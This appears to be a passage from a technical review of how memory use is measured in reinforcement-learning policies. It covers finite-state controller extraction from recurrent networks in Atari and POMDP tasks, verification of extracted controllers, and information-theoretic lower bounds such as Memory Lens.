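| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

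The Pong policy wins every point, and three of its four machines have three states, one for each action. As in Amnesia, the observation alone determines the next state, so these machines use no memory. The fourth machine has four states, one more than a memoryless policy with three actions needs.

In Freeway and Bowling, by contrast, the machines have a single observation symbol, so their actions don't depend on the screen. The Freeway policy goes up at every step. The Bowling policy carries out a fixed sequence of actions and then enters a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this isn't obvious from watching it play. The Bowling machine's 24 or 33 states only keep track of its place in the sequence. Under a definition that gives the controller a clock, like that of Dann and colleagues, the same policy would have a capacity of one.

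The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations. In Breakout, the number of states is enough to show that the machines use memory, because a memoryless policy with four actions needs at most four Moore states and these machines have at least eight. An eight-state Moore machine with four actions corresponds to a controller with two to eight memory states (one to three bits) if the action rule can read the observation. The network's 32 recurrent units could hold 1,024 bits if each is a 32-bit number.

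Before minimisation, the Pong machines had 373 to 383 states and 371 to 374 observation symbols, or nearly one symbol per state, and the proportions in Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders are similar. If most symbols occurred after only one state, the table can't show whether the same observation after a different state would have led to a different action, so a policy that uses memory could look memoryless. The games were also deterministic, so a machine that repeats a familiar run can get a perfect score without showing how the policy would respond to anything else.

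#### What went wrong in Breakout

Extraction can lose a rare but important piece of behaviour, as it did in Breakout. The original network scored 773. Right after Koul and colleagues inserted the autoencoders, the score fell to between 25 and 85, and further training raised it to between 377 and 423. They looked into the remaining gap and found that the converted network played well until it had cleared the first board. The player must then press the fire button to continue. Unlike the original network, the converted one didn't press it, and the game timed out.

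They traced the failure to the autoencoders, which reconstructed some rare situations poorly. An autoencoder is trained to keep its average error low, and a situation that arises once in a game adds little to that average. Behavioural memory capacity, however, counts rare and common histories equally.

The 8 to 11 states therefore belong to a policy that can't start the second board. The original policy might need more states, or its fire press might depend only on the image of an empty board and so take no extra memory. We can't tell which from the extracted machine, because it doesn't include that fire press.

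### Extracting controllers that can be verified

A finite machine is also much easier to check than a neural network. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) extract controllers to check whether a policy satisfies a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One requirement is that a robot must not hit an obstacle before it reaches its target. Others involve delivering an object from one place to another, or travelling back and forth between two places forever without a collision.

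Their method needs an exact model of the environment as a POMDP. It inserts a quantised bottleneck for the hidden state only, since the model already has finitely many observations, and extracts a controller from the modified network as Koul and colleagues do. The controller can use the current observation as well as the memory state to choose an action. Because the controller fixes how the agent chooses, it and the environment together form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with known probabilities. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability of meeting the requirement from every state of the chain by solving a system of linear equations.

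If the probability is too low, the model checker identifies the critical combinations of memory state and environment state. Carr and colleagues then check how random the controller's actions are in these combinations. A nearly uniform choice suggests that the network never learned what to do there, so they train it on more examples that begin in those states. If the controller strongly favors a wrong action, they enlarge the bottleneck to allow more memory states. In either case, they extract a new controller and check it again.

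A small example shows why a controller may need more memory. An agent starts in one of three places that look the same, with equal probability, and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds with probability only 1/3. Because its actions are already deterministic, the method adds memory. With two memory states, the controller can alternate between going up and going down, which meets the requirement.

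In a larger test, a robot had to cross a five-by-five grid without hitting the fixed obstacles or one that moved at random. The extracted controller succeeded with a probability of 0.95. The whole procedure took 312 seconds, most of it spent on training and extraction and just over two seconds on checking the controllers. PRISM-POMDP, an established tool that computes a policy directly from the model, exceeded the 12-gigabyte memory limit. On a four-by-four grid, PRISM-POMDP gave a bound of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the extracted controller.

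The method also scales to large environments. Carr and colleagues list a 30-by-30 grid at 4,045,840 states, and they obtained a controller for it with a success probability of 0.97 in about 17 hours. They generated the training data on a similar but smaller grid. The procedure ran out of time on a 40-by-40 grid.

The controllers were small. In an earlier version of the work, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) list controllers with between two and 16 memory states. The controller for the five-by-five grid had eight. The largest was for a 25-by-25 grid in which the agent can't see its position until it reaches the goal. It had 16 memory states and needed about 35 steps on average, whereas a controller the researchers designed by hand had 24 memory states and needed 531 steps. The later paper reports that performance usually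 levels off at six to eight memory states.

These numbers depend on how well the network learned to use memory as well as on what the task requires. In RockSample, another benchmark, a rover can check whether a rock is worth drilling before reaching it. Carr and colleagues trained the network on example runs from a planner that assumes the agent will soon see everything. That planner never checks a rock, so they had to force some checks into the data. The extracted controllers still earned less than those from a conventional solver, with 16.1 against 18.0 on the smallest version. On the largest version, the best controller with a single memory state drilled nothing and drove straight to the exit, because it couldn't remember the result of a check.

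Carr and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the extracted controller and don't carry over directly to the network. This hardly matters for their purpose, because an engineer can use the controller in place of the network. But someone measuring the network's memory can't substitute the controller, and the controller's high probability of success doesn't show that it acts like the network.

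### Larger policies and language models

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work for problems in which the agent doesn't know which of several environment models is the true one. It extracts controllers from recurrent policies in two ways, both starting from recorded sequences of observations and actions. The first uses Alergia, an algorithm that arranges the sequences in a tree and merges branches whose continuations have similar frequencies. The second trains a new recurrent network, with a built-in encoding of the hidden state, to match the policy's decisions. Both methods aim to match the sampled runs as closely as possible, so they too can miss behaviour that is rare in those runs.

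The recurrent networks in these experiments are small. The Atari policies had 32 recurrent units, and the 500-unit networks in the work on L\* had learned languages that need about ten states. Language models are far larger, and most are transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state to divide up. Transformers carry information forward in the context, the recent text that the model can read.

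In principle, such a model is a finite-state machine too. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. Each possible context is a state, and reading a new token (a word or part of a word) appends it and drops the oldest. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens would give 10^500,000 states. This number is an upper limit on what the model can store, and it would be the same for a model that ignored everything except the last token. Measuring how much memory the model's behaviour needs would require merging all the contexts that lead to the same behaviour, and there are far too many contexts to list.

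*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines for agents based on language models. It uses records of the steps the agents took and doesn't need access to the model's internal activity. Building a machine takes milliseconds. The machines can predict an agent's next step, warn of a failure and stop a run early. When used to store past workflows, they also outperformed an existing method called AWM on all eight datasets.

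However, the size of these machines is a poor measure of the agent's memory. They are directly-follows machines, a term from process mining, where a directly-follows model has one state for each kind of step and a transition wherever one step came immediately after another. Such a model can represent only the latest step. If it were built from the corridor policy's actions, it would have one state each for forward, left and right, and would allow either turn after any step forward. The policy needs four memory states to choose the correct turn, but none of the machine's states can record a cue.

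## Why extracted state counts vary

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) describes two finite-state machines extracted from a network that plays Space Invaders, using quantised bottlenecks of different sizes. After minimisation, one machine had 30 states and the other had 11, and both scored 1,820 points. If both act exactly as the network does, 11 states are enough, and the extraction added the other 19 in the larger machine.

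Danesh and colleagues wanted to understand how such policies work, and found that minimal machines helped little. In their minimal Pong machine, four screens that look quite different to a person all lead to the same state. They therefore started from the unminimised machines, which have hundreds or thousands of states, and simplified them in other ways.

### Decision points and pruning

The experiments covered seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks with some randomness: swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander).

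The "interpretable reductions" change only how a machine is drawn. A chain of states that always follow one another becomes a single arrow labelled with its length. Several arrows between the same two states become one. A loop that the machine runs through only once per visit becomes part of the chain, and so does the stretch at the start of a game when actions have no effect. Only the decision points remain, which are the states whose successor depends on the observation. One Bowling machine has 630 states but only five decision points.

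Functional pruning then tests whether the decisions matter. It removes the least-used branch at a decision point, so the machine follows the most-used branch instead. If the score holds up in new runs, the branch stays out. Otherwise, the procedure restores the branch and tries the next one.

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, so the pruned machines play a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, one pruned machine scored 20 points higher than before pruning. But in the control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot each kept two decision points, and Lunar Lander kept 184 of 195 with one pair of bottlenecks and 230 of 249 with the other.

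One Pong machine shows what the removed decisions were like. After the reductions, it had a single decision point, reached once per round, where it chose between loops of actions that all won the point. Danesh and colleagues compared two screens and found them almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a different loop for each, although one loop was enough.

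A pruned machine is a different policy with the same score. The original Pong policy responds to the ball's starting position, so a count of the states its behaviour needs must include that response, just as a count for a corridor policy would include a pointless reaction to the wall colour. Pruning is still informative about the game, because it proves that a policy can score just as well without that response.

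### Two readings of Pong

The other Pong machine had 383 states and 369 observation symbols. Even before pruning, it had no decision points, because each state had only one successor. It looks like a counter that steps through a fixed sequence of actions whatever is on the screen. Yet minimisation reduced it to three states, all of them decision points, and 12 symbols. Koul and colleagues had interpreted their own three-state Pong machines as memoryless.

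A smaller loop shows how one recording can support both conclusions. Suppose a policy repeats four steps. It sees screens *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and responds with up, up, down and stay. The extracted machine has four states and four symbols, so its transition table has 16 entries, but the recording fills only four of them: *b* after state 1, *c* after state 2, *d* after state 3 and *a* after state 4. There are two simple ways to fill the blanks:

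- **Each state always has the same successor.** The screen then makes no difference, and the machine is a counter with four states and one symbol.
- **Each screen always leads to the same state.** The previous state then makes no difference. The two "up" states merge, which leaves three Moore states, one per action, and no memory.

Both machines reproduce the recording perfectly.

The Pong table has 383 × 369 = 141,327 entries. If each state occurred with only one symbol, the recording filled 383 of them, or about 0.3%, and at least 355 of the 369 symbols occurred in one state only. That the same behaviour fits both readings is an inference from these dimensions, but the results for Bowling point the same way. Koul and colleagues' Bowling machines are counters with a single symbol, whereas those of Danesh and colleagues have five states and 19 symbols, or four states and 12. All of these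 machines score 60. (The two teams trained separate networks with slightly different layers, so the policies may differ too.)

More recordings wouldn't show whether the network is counting steps or responding to the screen. When the game, the policy and the starting position are all fixed, every run is the same. The step determines the screen, and as long as no screen repeats within the loop, the screen also determines the step. Distinguishing the two explanations would require showing the network a familiar screen at the wrong step, for instance by freezing the game for a random number of frames. A counter would continue its sequence, while a memoryless policy would respond to the frozen screen. But the network never trained on frozen games, so it might do something that fits neither explanation.

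Whether the machine can use the screen affects the state count under some conventions but not others. A controller with a clock needs only one memory state either way. Without a clock, a Moore machine needs three states if it can use the screen and possibly hundreds if it can't. It is fair to say that three states are enough to produce this behaviour in this game, but that is not evidence that the network uses the screen. Danesh and colleagues conclude from the pruned Boxing machine that the policy relies on memory rather than observations, but their evidence is a machine with 1,274 states and 1,270 symbols, which also leaves open whether the network uses the screen.

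### How finely the method divides things

The results of Danesh and colleagues show how much the number of states can move when only the bottlenecks change.

| Game | Units (memory, observation) | States before minimisation | Symbols before | States after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32, 50 | 383 | 369 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 64, 100 | 384 | 369 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
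| Breakout | 32, 50 | 2,479 | 2,466 | 8 | 404 | 404 |
| Breakout | 64, 100 | 1,659 | 1,608 | 11 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 32, 50 | 728 | 716 | 21 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 64, 100 | 895 | 876 | 9 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 32, 50 | 1,700 | 1,709 | 30 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Space Invaders | 64, 100 | 1,914 | 1,852 | 11 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Lunar Lander | 32, 32 | 1,426 | 1,150 | 41 | 180.4 | 165 |
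| Lunar Lander | 32, 64 | 1,389 | 1,437 | 19 | 204.9 | 147 |

State counts don't consistently rise or fall with bottleneck size. Larger bottlenecks gave more states in Pong and Breakout but far fewer in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The number of possible codes doesn't explain this. For Space Invaders, going from 32 to 64 memory units raised the number of possible codes from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, but the number that occurred rose only from 1,700 to 1,914. In Lunar Lander, the number of memory states after minimisation fell by more than half when only the size of the observation bottleneck changed.

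The count can depend more on the bottleneck than on how well the policy plays. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained with R2D2, a newer learning algorithm. In Space Invaders, these networks scored about 51,000, 28 times the older network's score. Their minimal machines had 28 and 9 states, compared with 30 and 11 for the older network.

Some extraction methods let the user set the number of memory states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* extracted controllers for a maze with two methods. Alergia gave an average of 20 memory states and a value of 8.52. The other method, which trains a substitute network with a fixed number of memory states, gave 3 states and a value of 8.54. It also gave 3 states for all six other problems in the comparison, which ranged from a network-control task to a drone. Alergia's count depends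 on the statistical test that decides whether to merge two branches of recorded behaviour. The researchers chose a test that separates states better and produces slightly larger controllers.

When a policy's actions are continuous, the state count also depends on how coarsely they are rounded. Each state of a Moore machine outputs a single action, so a policy that can set a motor to any force would need a separate state for every force it uses. *A2* (2019) rounds a continuous controller's actions to a small set before extracting a machine. The machine still needs at least one state for each rounded action it uses, so finer rounding can raise the minimum count.

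The extracted state count also depends on how long the network has trained. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to track whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones, which takes two states. They extracted a state machine after every pass through the training data, which contained all strings of up to ten digits. At first the machine had a few states. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, or 2,047 states in total. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the machine was finite for strings of any length, and the network could then handle strings of up to 10,000 digits.

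This drop in the count reflects a real change in behaviour, because the tree gives no rule for longer strings. But some of the remaining states are redundant, and only minimisation removes them. According to van Rossem and Saxe, the hidden states for short strings often fail to merge even when those for long strings do.

### Transitions nobody recorded

The treatment of blanks can change the count even when nobody disputes the behaviour. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small recurrent controllers to add binary numbers on a grid, where the controller reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. They extracted a machine with 22 states from one controller and a machine with 17 from another. The hand-written program that supplied the training examples has 11. All three numbers include a halting state, and all three machines take exactly the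 same actions on every valid sum, however long. (GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them.)

The 22-state machine came from grouping hidden states by distance. The method links any two hidden states that are closer than a threshold and puts all states connected by a chain of links in the same group. If a group contains contradictory actions, the method halves the threshold and starts again. It leaves unrecorded transitions undefined, and later merges two states only if both have recorded transitions for exactly the same symbols. Koul and colleagues' minimisation can merge states even when one lacks a transition that the other has. The same transition table can therefore produce more states under the first rule than under the second.

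The 17-state machine has a transition for every state and symbol because Papazov and colleagues extracted it from a network whose weights define them all, including transitions for symbols the controller can never receive in a given state. If the machine also matched the 11-state program on those symbols, minimisation would have reduced it to 11 states or fewer, so the extra states can only come from how it handles inputs that never occur.

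Papazov and colleagues also check whether they have recorded enough runs by adding them one at a time and noting when the extracted machine stops changing. For binary addition, it stayed the same from the fourth run of 100 onwards. For decimal multiplication, it kept changing until run 1,870 of 2,000, even though most of those runs used inputs chosen to reach rare transitions. They stress that a long stretch without changes is evidence, but not proof, that the machine is complete.

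In a random environment, this kind of check may never produce a stable count. Danesh and colleagues tried their method on randomised versions of the Atari games and found that different runs shared some states but mostly passed through separate ones. They suggest that the quantisation may be too crude to recognise similar situations, or that the network may store many separate action patterns and pick whichever fits best. The large count would be correct under the second explanation, but under the first it would mostly depend on the length of the recording.

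Minimisation can also lower a machine's score when the environment is random. None of the 14 minimal Atari machines lost any points, but both Lunar Lander machines did, as the table above shows, and so did both Acrobot machines. Minimisation is exact only for the recorded transitions. A deterministic game uses only these, but each new landing probably reaches some transitions that were blank in the recording, where the merged states determine what the minimised machine does.

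A drop in performance can also mean that the extracted machine has too few states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports one problem where the extracted controllers fell further behind the network as the network improved. The same substitute network matched the original when it was retrained with continuous memory. The limit on memory had caused the gap, so the number of states in those controllers was too low an estimate for the network.

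### Policies with no finite machine

For some policies, no finite machine is exact. The best policy for a partially observable problem may have to track a probability that can take infinitely many values.

Suppose a target is on the left or the right. Before each reading it changes sides with probability 1/4, and a sensor then reports the correct side with probability 3/4. After each reading, the policy works out the probability *p* that the target is on the left, and points left with exactly that probability. Allowing for a possible change of sides turns the old *p* into *r* = 1/4 + *p*/2, and the new reading then gives:

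after "left": p = 3r / (1 + 2r)

after "right": p = r / (3 − 2r)

Starting from 0.5, a run of "left" readings gives action probabilities of 0.75, 0.833, 0.857, 0.864 and so on, which approach 0.866 but never reach it. Each probability is different and needs its own state, so an exact machine would have infinitely many states.

At a tolerance of 0.15, two Moore states are enough. After a "left" reading, *p* lies between 0.582 and 0.866 whatever came before, and after a "right" reading it lies between 0.134 and 0.418. A machine that points left with probability 0.724 after "left" and 0.276 after "right" is never off by more than 0.15.

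At a tolerance of 0.03, the machine has to store the last three readings, which takes eight states. Fewer states aren't enough because the policy produces eight values of *p* that are all more than 0.06 apart, and one state's output can't be within 0.03 of two of them. If the action rule can read the current observation, the machine needs only one state at the looser tolerance, which makes the policy memoryless, and four states, or two bits, at 0.03.

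A policy that only points to the likelier side is exactly memoryless, because the latest reading always decides which side that is. A network implementing this policy could still compute *p* in its hidden state before answering. Quantising that hidden state more and more finely would then yield more and more states, and only minimisation would show that they aren't necessary for the behaviour.

A tolerance doesn't always make the machine finite. If the target never moves, *p* depends on how many more "left" than "right" readings there have been, and this lead can grow without limit. A finite machine must eventually use the same state for two different leads. After enough "right" readings to cancel the smaller lead, *p* is 0.5 in one case and at least 0.75 in the other, but the machine is still in the same state for both, so it is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Such histories are rare,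 however. A 21-state machine that stops counting at a lead of ten in either direction is off by more than 0.04 in only about one step in 6,600 in the long run. This policy therefore needs infinitely many states if the tolerance has to hold after every history, but only 21 if it has to hold after nearly all that occur.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking they are all finite-state machines. Papazov and colleagues point out that this helps little, because a controller with 11 32-bit hidden numbers can have up to 2³⁵² states.

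### What a reported count needs to include

Two state counts are comparable only if their authors report the following, and the answers match or someone can convert between them:

1. **The type of machine.** This includes whether the action rule reads the current observation, whether the controller has a clock, whether its updates can be random, and whether halting states count.
2. **The settings.** For a quantised bottleneck these are the sizes of both autoencoders, and for other methods the distance threshold, the statistical test or the number of states the user asked for. Counts at several settings are much more useful than one.
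3. **The recorded runs.** A reader needs to know how many there were, how much they varied, and whether new states were still appearing at the end.
4. **The treatment of blanks.** Merging across them lowers the count and keeping them distinct raises it.
5. **The match with the network.** This should compare actions in new runs, with a stated tolerance. Scores aren't enough, since pruning changed what the Atari machines did without costing them any points.

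By this standard, the count of three states for Pong is usable. It applies to a Moore machine without a clock, for one deterministic game, with blanks filled in to make the machine as small as possible. The counts of 41 and 19 states for Lunar Lander are not usable, because those machines score 15 and 58 points less than the machines they came from. Their sizes therefore describe two new policies, and the original policy's memory use remains unknown.

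## Bits that pass from the past to the next action

The number of states found in a trained network depends heavily on the method used to extract a state machine from it. Dann and colleagues' method, Memory Lens, estimates how many bits the past contributes to the next action without extracting a state machine. It needs only a recording of what a policy observed and did. Because it treats the agent as a black box, it would in principle also work on people and animals.

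### Splitting the past by step

Write Xₜ for the observation at step *t*, Aₜ for the action, and Zₜ for the full record of the step: observation, action and reward. Memory Lens estimates a series of terms:

M₀ = I(Aₜ; Xₜ)

M₁ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋₁ | Xₜ)

M₂ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋₂ | Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁)

Mᵢ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋ᵢ | Xₜ and all steps more recent than t − i)

M₀ is the information the current observation provides about the action, which requires no memory. M₁ is what the previous step adds, given the current observation. M₂ is what the step before that adds, given both, and so on back to the start of the episode.

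Each bit is counted at the most recent step that reveals it, which may be later than the step when the policy learned it. The cart may have picked up its load several moves ago, but its previous position shows which way it is going, so the cart's average of 0.75 bits falls entirely under M₁. In the corridor, nothing after step 1 repeats the first cue, so the bit that determines the turn at junction one (step 5) falls under M₄. A policy whose only nonzero term is a large M₁ may still be acting on something that happened long ago.

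### Why the sum is a lower bound

The sum M₁ + M₂ + … never exceeds log₂ C(π), the logarithm of the policy's behavioural memory capacity. To see why, take any controller that reproduces the policy with *K* memory states, and let Y be its memory state just before Xₜ arrives.

1. Each term is a drop in uncertainty about the action. M₁ is H(Aₜ|Xₜ) − H(Aₜ|Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁), and M₂ starts from the entropy at which M₁ ends. The intermediate entropies cancel, which leaves I(Aₜ; past | Xₜ).
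2. The controller chooses its action from Y and Xₜ alone, with the same probabilities as the policy. For someone who knows Y and Xₜ, the rest of the past adds nothing. Since the past determines Y, I(Aₜ; past | Xₜ) = I(Aₜ; Y | Xₜ).
3. This equals H(Y|Xₜ) − H(Y|Xₜ, Aₜ). Entropy is never negative, so the result is at most H(Y|Xₜ).
4. Knowing Xₜ can't raise the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|Xₜ) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ K.
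5. All this holds for every controller that reproduces the policy, including the smallest, for which K = C(π).

Dann and colleagues also prove that the bound still holds if one counts only certain situations, provided that the history and the current observation determine which situations those are. Restricting the count can make the bound much tighter. In the corridor, the past contributes an average of 2/9 (about 0.22) bits per action over all nine steps, but 1 bit if one counts only arrivals at junction one.

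### What a single action can reveal

In the corridor, even the highest value of this measure, 1 bit, underestimates the policy's memory. On the first step and the blank steps, the policy walks forward whatever it remembers, so the past contributes nothing to the action. At each junction, the past contributes one bit. But the policy has to carry two bits until it reaches the first junction, and no single action depends on both. The best lower bound from single actions is therefore two memory states, but the policy needs four.

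With |A| possible actions, the sum of the terms is at most log₂ |A|, which is why the cart's limit is one bit per choice. Measuring one action at a time can therefore never show that a policy needs more than |A| memory states. In the guessing problem of van der Vegt and colleagues, an agent that has passed twenty forks must remember twenty bits, but each guess picks one of 40 environments and so reveals at most 5.3 bits.

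Random actions also make this measure understate memory. If a policy follows a fair left-or-right cue nine times in ten, its turn carries only 0.53 bits about the cue, but the policy must remember the full bit to produce those probabilities. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping situations that share an observation and call for the same action probabilities, then taking the entropy of the group given the observation. They prove that this is the least information about the history that a memory needs for the current action. In the cue example, it is 1 bit. However, like a state count, it treats trivial differences in the action probabilities the same as large ones.

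### Forty-nine Atari games

Dann and colleagues applied Memory Lens to their four-frame Atari networks. These are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future score for each action. Each network was trained on one of 49 games for 50 million steps. Terms beyond M₃ cannot be above zero, because the networks receive only three past frames. The networks also choose actions at random 5% of the time, which lowers the ceiling from 2 bits to 1.71 when there are four actions.

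The researchers recorded 10,000 games per network, each up to 10,000 steps long, and pooled all the steps. To estimate a term, they wrote it as a combination of four joint entropies. For example:

M₁ = H(Aₜ, Xₜ) + H(Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁) − H(Aₜ, Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁) − H(Xₜ)

Each entropy comes from counting how often every combination of values occurs. Plain frequencies give entropies that are too low when data are scarce, so Dann and colleagues used Grassberger's corrected estimator. Other estimators gave very similar results.

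No correction helps much when most combinations occur only once. Suppose a memoryless policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one screen recurs often but always after a different past. Each past in the recording then seems to determine the action, so the estimate is one bit when the true value is zero. The opposite error occurs if no screen ever recurs, because each screen then seems to determine the action by itself and every term from M₁ onwards comes out as zero.

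To guard against false positives, Dann and colleagues replaced the recorded actions with random ones, drawn at each action's overall frequency, and estimated the term again. They repeated this 100 times and called the original estimate significant if it was at least as high as the 95th value in ascending order. In the coin example, the random actions also give about one bit, so the original estimate is an artefact.

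This test can miss real memory, because replacing the actions with random ones also removes their connection to the current screen. For example, four actions might be equally common overall, but only two possible on any given screen, with the past determining which one the policy takes. If pasts rarely repeat, the estimate is about one bit for the real actions and about two for the random ones, so the term fails the test. A nonsignificant term is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't use that frame.

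Dann and colleagues found that memory use differed sharply across the 49 games. They show M₀ to M₃ for each game in a bar chart, leaving out terms that failed the test, and don't discuss individual games. All the networks had the same storage ceiling, so knowing the ceiling alone would not have been enough to detect these differences.

### Continuous observations and robots

Memory Lens assumes discrete observations and actions. Camera images and joint angles almost never recur exactly, so there are no repeats to count unless someone rounds the data first, and rounding can create apparent memory. For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20.0 degrees, but its log records only whole degrees. A logged reading of 20 could then be on either side of the threshold. If the previous reading was 19, the temperature is probably still below 20.0, so the heating is more likely to be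 on. The previous reading therefore helps predict the action, even though the thermostat uses only the current temperature.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, work with continuous robot data and use the same conditional mutual information as a training goal instead of estimating it from counts. Their policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one task, the robot watches a video of a cube being moved and must then move the cube in the same manner. The manner differs between videos, but the robot's view when it starts is the same. A learned selector picks 64 small patches from earlier images as the memory *m*, and the robot chooses its action *a* from *m* and the current observation *o*. Training relies on a lower bound:

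I(a; m | o) ≥ H(a | o) + average of log π(a | o, m)

The last term measures how well the policy π predicts the demonstrated actions. No policy can predict them better on average than one that outputs their true probabilities, so the right-hand side never exceeds the left. Since H(a|o) depends only on the data, better predictions always raise the bound.

Reporting a number of bits would still require knowing H(a|o). Yu and colleagues also note that they train with a substitute loss that doesn't bound the likelihood. Their evidence for memory is therefore the robots' success rate. On 16 simulated tasks, policies succeeded in 38.6% of episodes with the selected patches and 17.9% without memory. On a real robot, they succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with memory and 3 of 40 without. In a task that required copying a drawn pattern, the memoryless policy failed in nine of ten trials, and eight of those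 failures began with the same leftward move whatever the video had shown.

Success rates depend on much besides memory. In a peg-insertion task, no method succeeded more than 3.3% of the time, which Yu and colleagues attribute to imprecise insertion. They also keep past actions out of the memory, because consecutive actions in demonstrations are often alike and a policy might learn to repeat its last one. Memory Lens would correctly count such repetition as memory use by the policy, even though it doesn't help with the task.

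### Distance instead of bits

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, measure how far back a policy's actions depend on its observations. They take a window of *T* steps and calculate how strongly each output of the network responds to a tiny change in each earlier observation. For the observation at step *t*, they average this sensitivity over all later outputs in the window to get a weight wₜ. The temporal range is then a weighted average:

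range = Σ wₜ (T − t) / Σ wₜ

This needs access to the network's gradients, but it works directly on continuous observations. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested it on tasks in which the policy must output the observation from exactly *k* steps ago. The four architectures they tried included the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and Long Expressive Memory (LEM), both recurrent networks.

| Steps back the task requires | Range, GRU | Range, LEM |
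|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 16.6 |

The range mostly rises with *k*, but it is a poor estimate of *k*. On the one-step task, both networks earned about 98% of the best return, yet their ranges were 8.4 and 10.6.

Part of the error comes from the formula, which uses the distance from an observation to the end of the window, T − t, instead of the distance to the action it influenced. A policy that perfectly copies the previous observation at every step would have a range of (T − 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)), which is 7.7 for a window of 32 steps and grows with the window. The paper derives a range of exactly *k* for these tasks, but that calculation counts only the last output in the window.

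Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They rebuilt the network's hidden state at every step from only the last *m* observations and recorded the return. In a pole-balancing task with full information, a third architecture (LSTM) earned its best return from the latest observation alone, although its temporal range was 9.6. A network's output can therefore be sensitive to old observations that it doesn't need to perform well.

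Older history sometimes lowered performance. A large LEM network scored 0.56 on the ten-step copying task with its full history and 0.98 with only the last 18 observations. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which irrelevant past events contaminate a recurrent network's state and corrupt its policy. The count of bits that pass from the past to an action includes harmful influences like these, so a high count doesn't mean that the policy uses its memory well.

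### Longer sequences and chosen observations

Looking at more than one action raises the upper limit, since *n* actions can carry up to n log₂ |A| bits. For each action after a chosen moment, we calculate how much information the past before that moment adds about the action, given everything that has happened since, and sum the results. The total can't exceed log₂ C(π), because the information has to pass through the memory state at the chosen moment. Right after the corridor's first step, the turns at junctions one and two contribute one bit each. The total of 2 bits equals log₂ 4, the maximum for the policy's four memory states.

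Conditioning on events that follow an action can make a memoryless policy appear to use memory. Suppose such a policy presses one of two buttons at random, and a lamp then lights up if the button matches a cue shown earlier. Anyone who knows the cue and whether the lamp is lit can work out which button was pressed. Conditioning on the lamp would therefore make the past seem to contribute one bit to a random choice. Longer sequences need far more data, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length.

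Another limitation is that Memory Lens analyzes recorded runs without changing the observations. If the first cue in the corridor pointed left in every run, the past would contribute zero bits at junction one, even if the policy would have turned right after a right cue. The measure is also zero for Koul and colleagues' Pong policy, whether the network counts steps or uses the screen, because each screen always follows the same past. Someone who controls the observations can test for memory use in these cases by showing both cues equally often or freezing the game. Dann and colleagues suggest training a second agent to find the observations that make the first use the most memory.

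*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) combines both ideas in a general theory of systems that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. For a policy, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if, for every sequence of future inputs, they give the same probabilities for all future outputs. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-transducer.

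This is much like the Myhill–Nerode grouping, extended to random outputs and infinitely long pasts. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict future outputs as well as the entire past does. They also prove that no other equally predictive grouping of pasts has lower entropy, and that the causal-state grouping is essentially unique.

The entropy of the causal states depends on the inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example that outputs 1 only if the current and previous inputs are both 0, so it has two causal states, one for each value of the previous input. The entropy is zero if the input is always 1 and one bit if the inputs are fair coin tosses. To remove the dependence on a particular environment, they define the channel complexity as the highest entropy that any input process can produce. It is at most the logarithm of the number of causal states, and in this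 example it equals that maximum, one bit.
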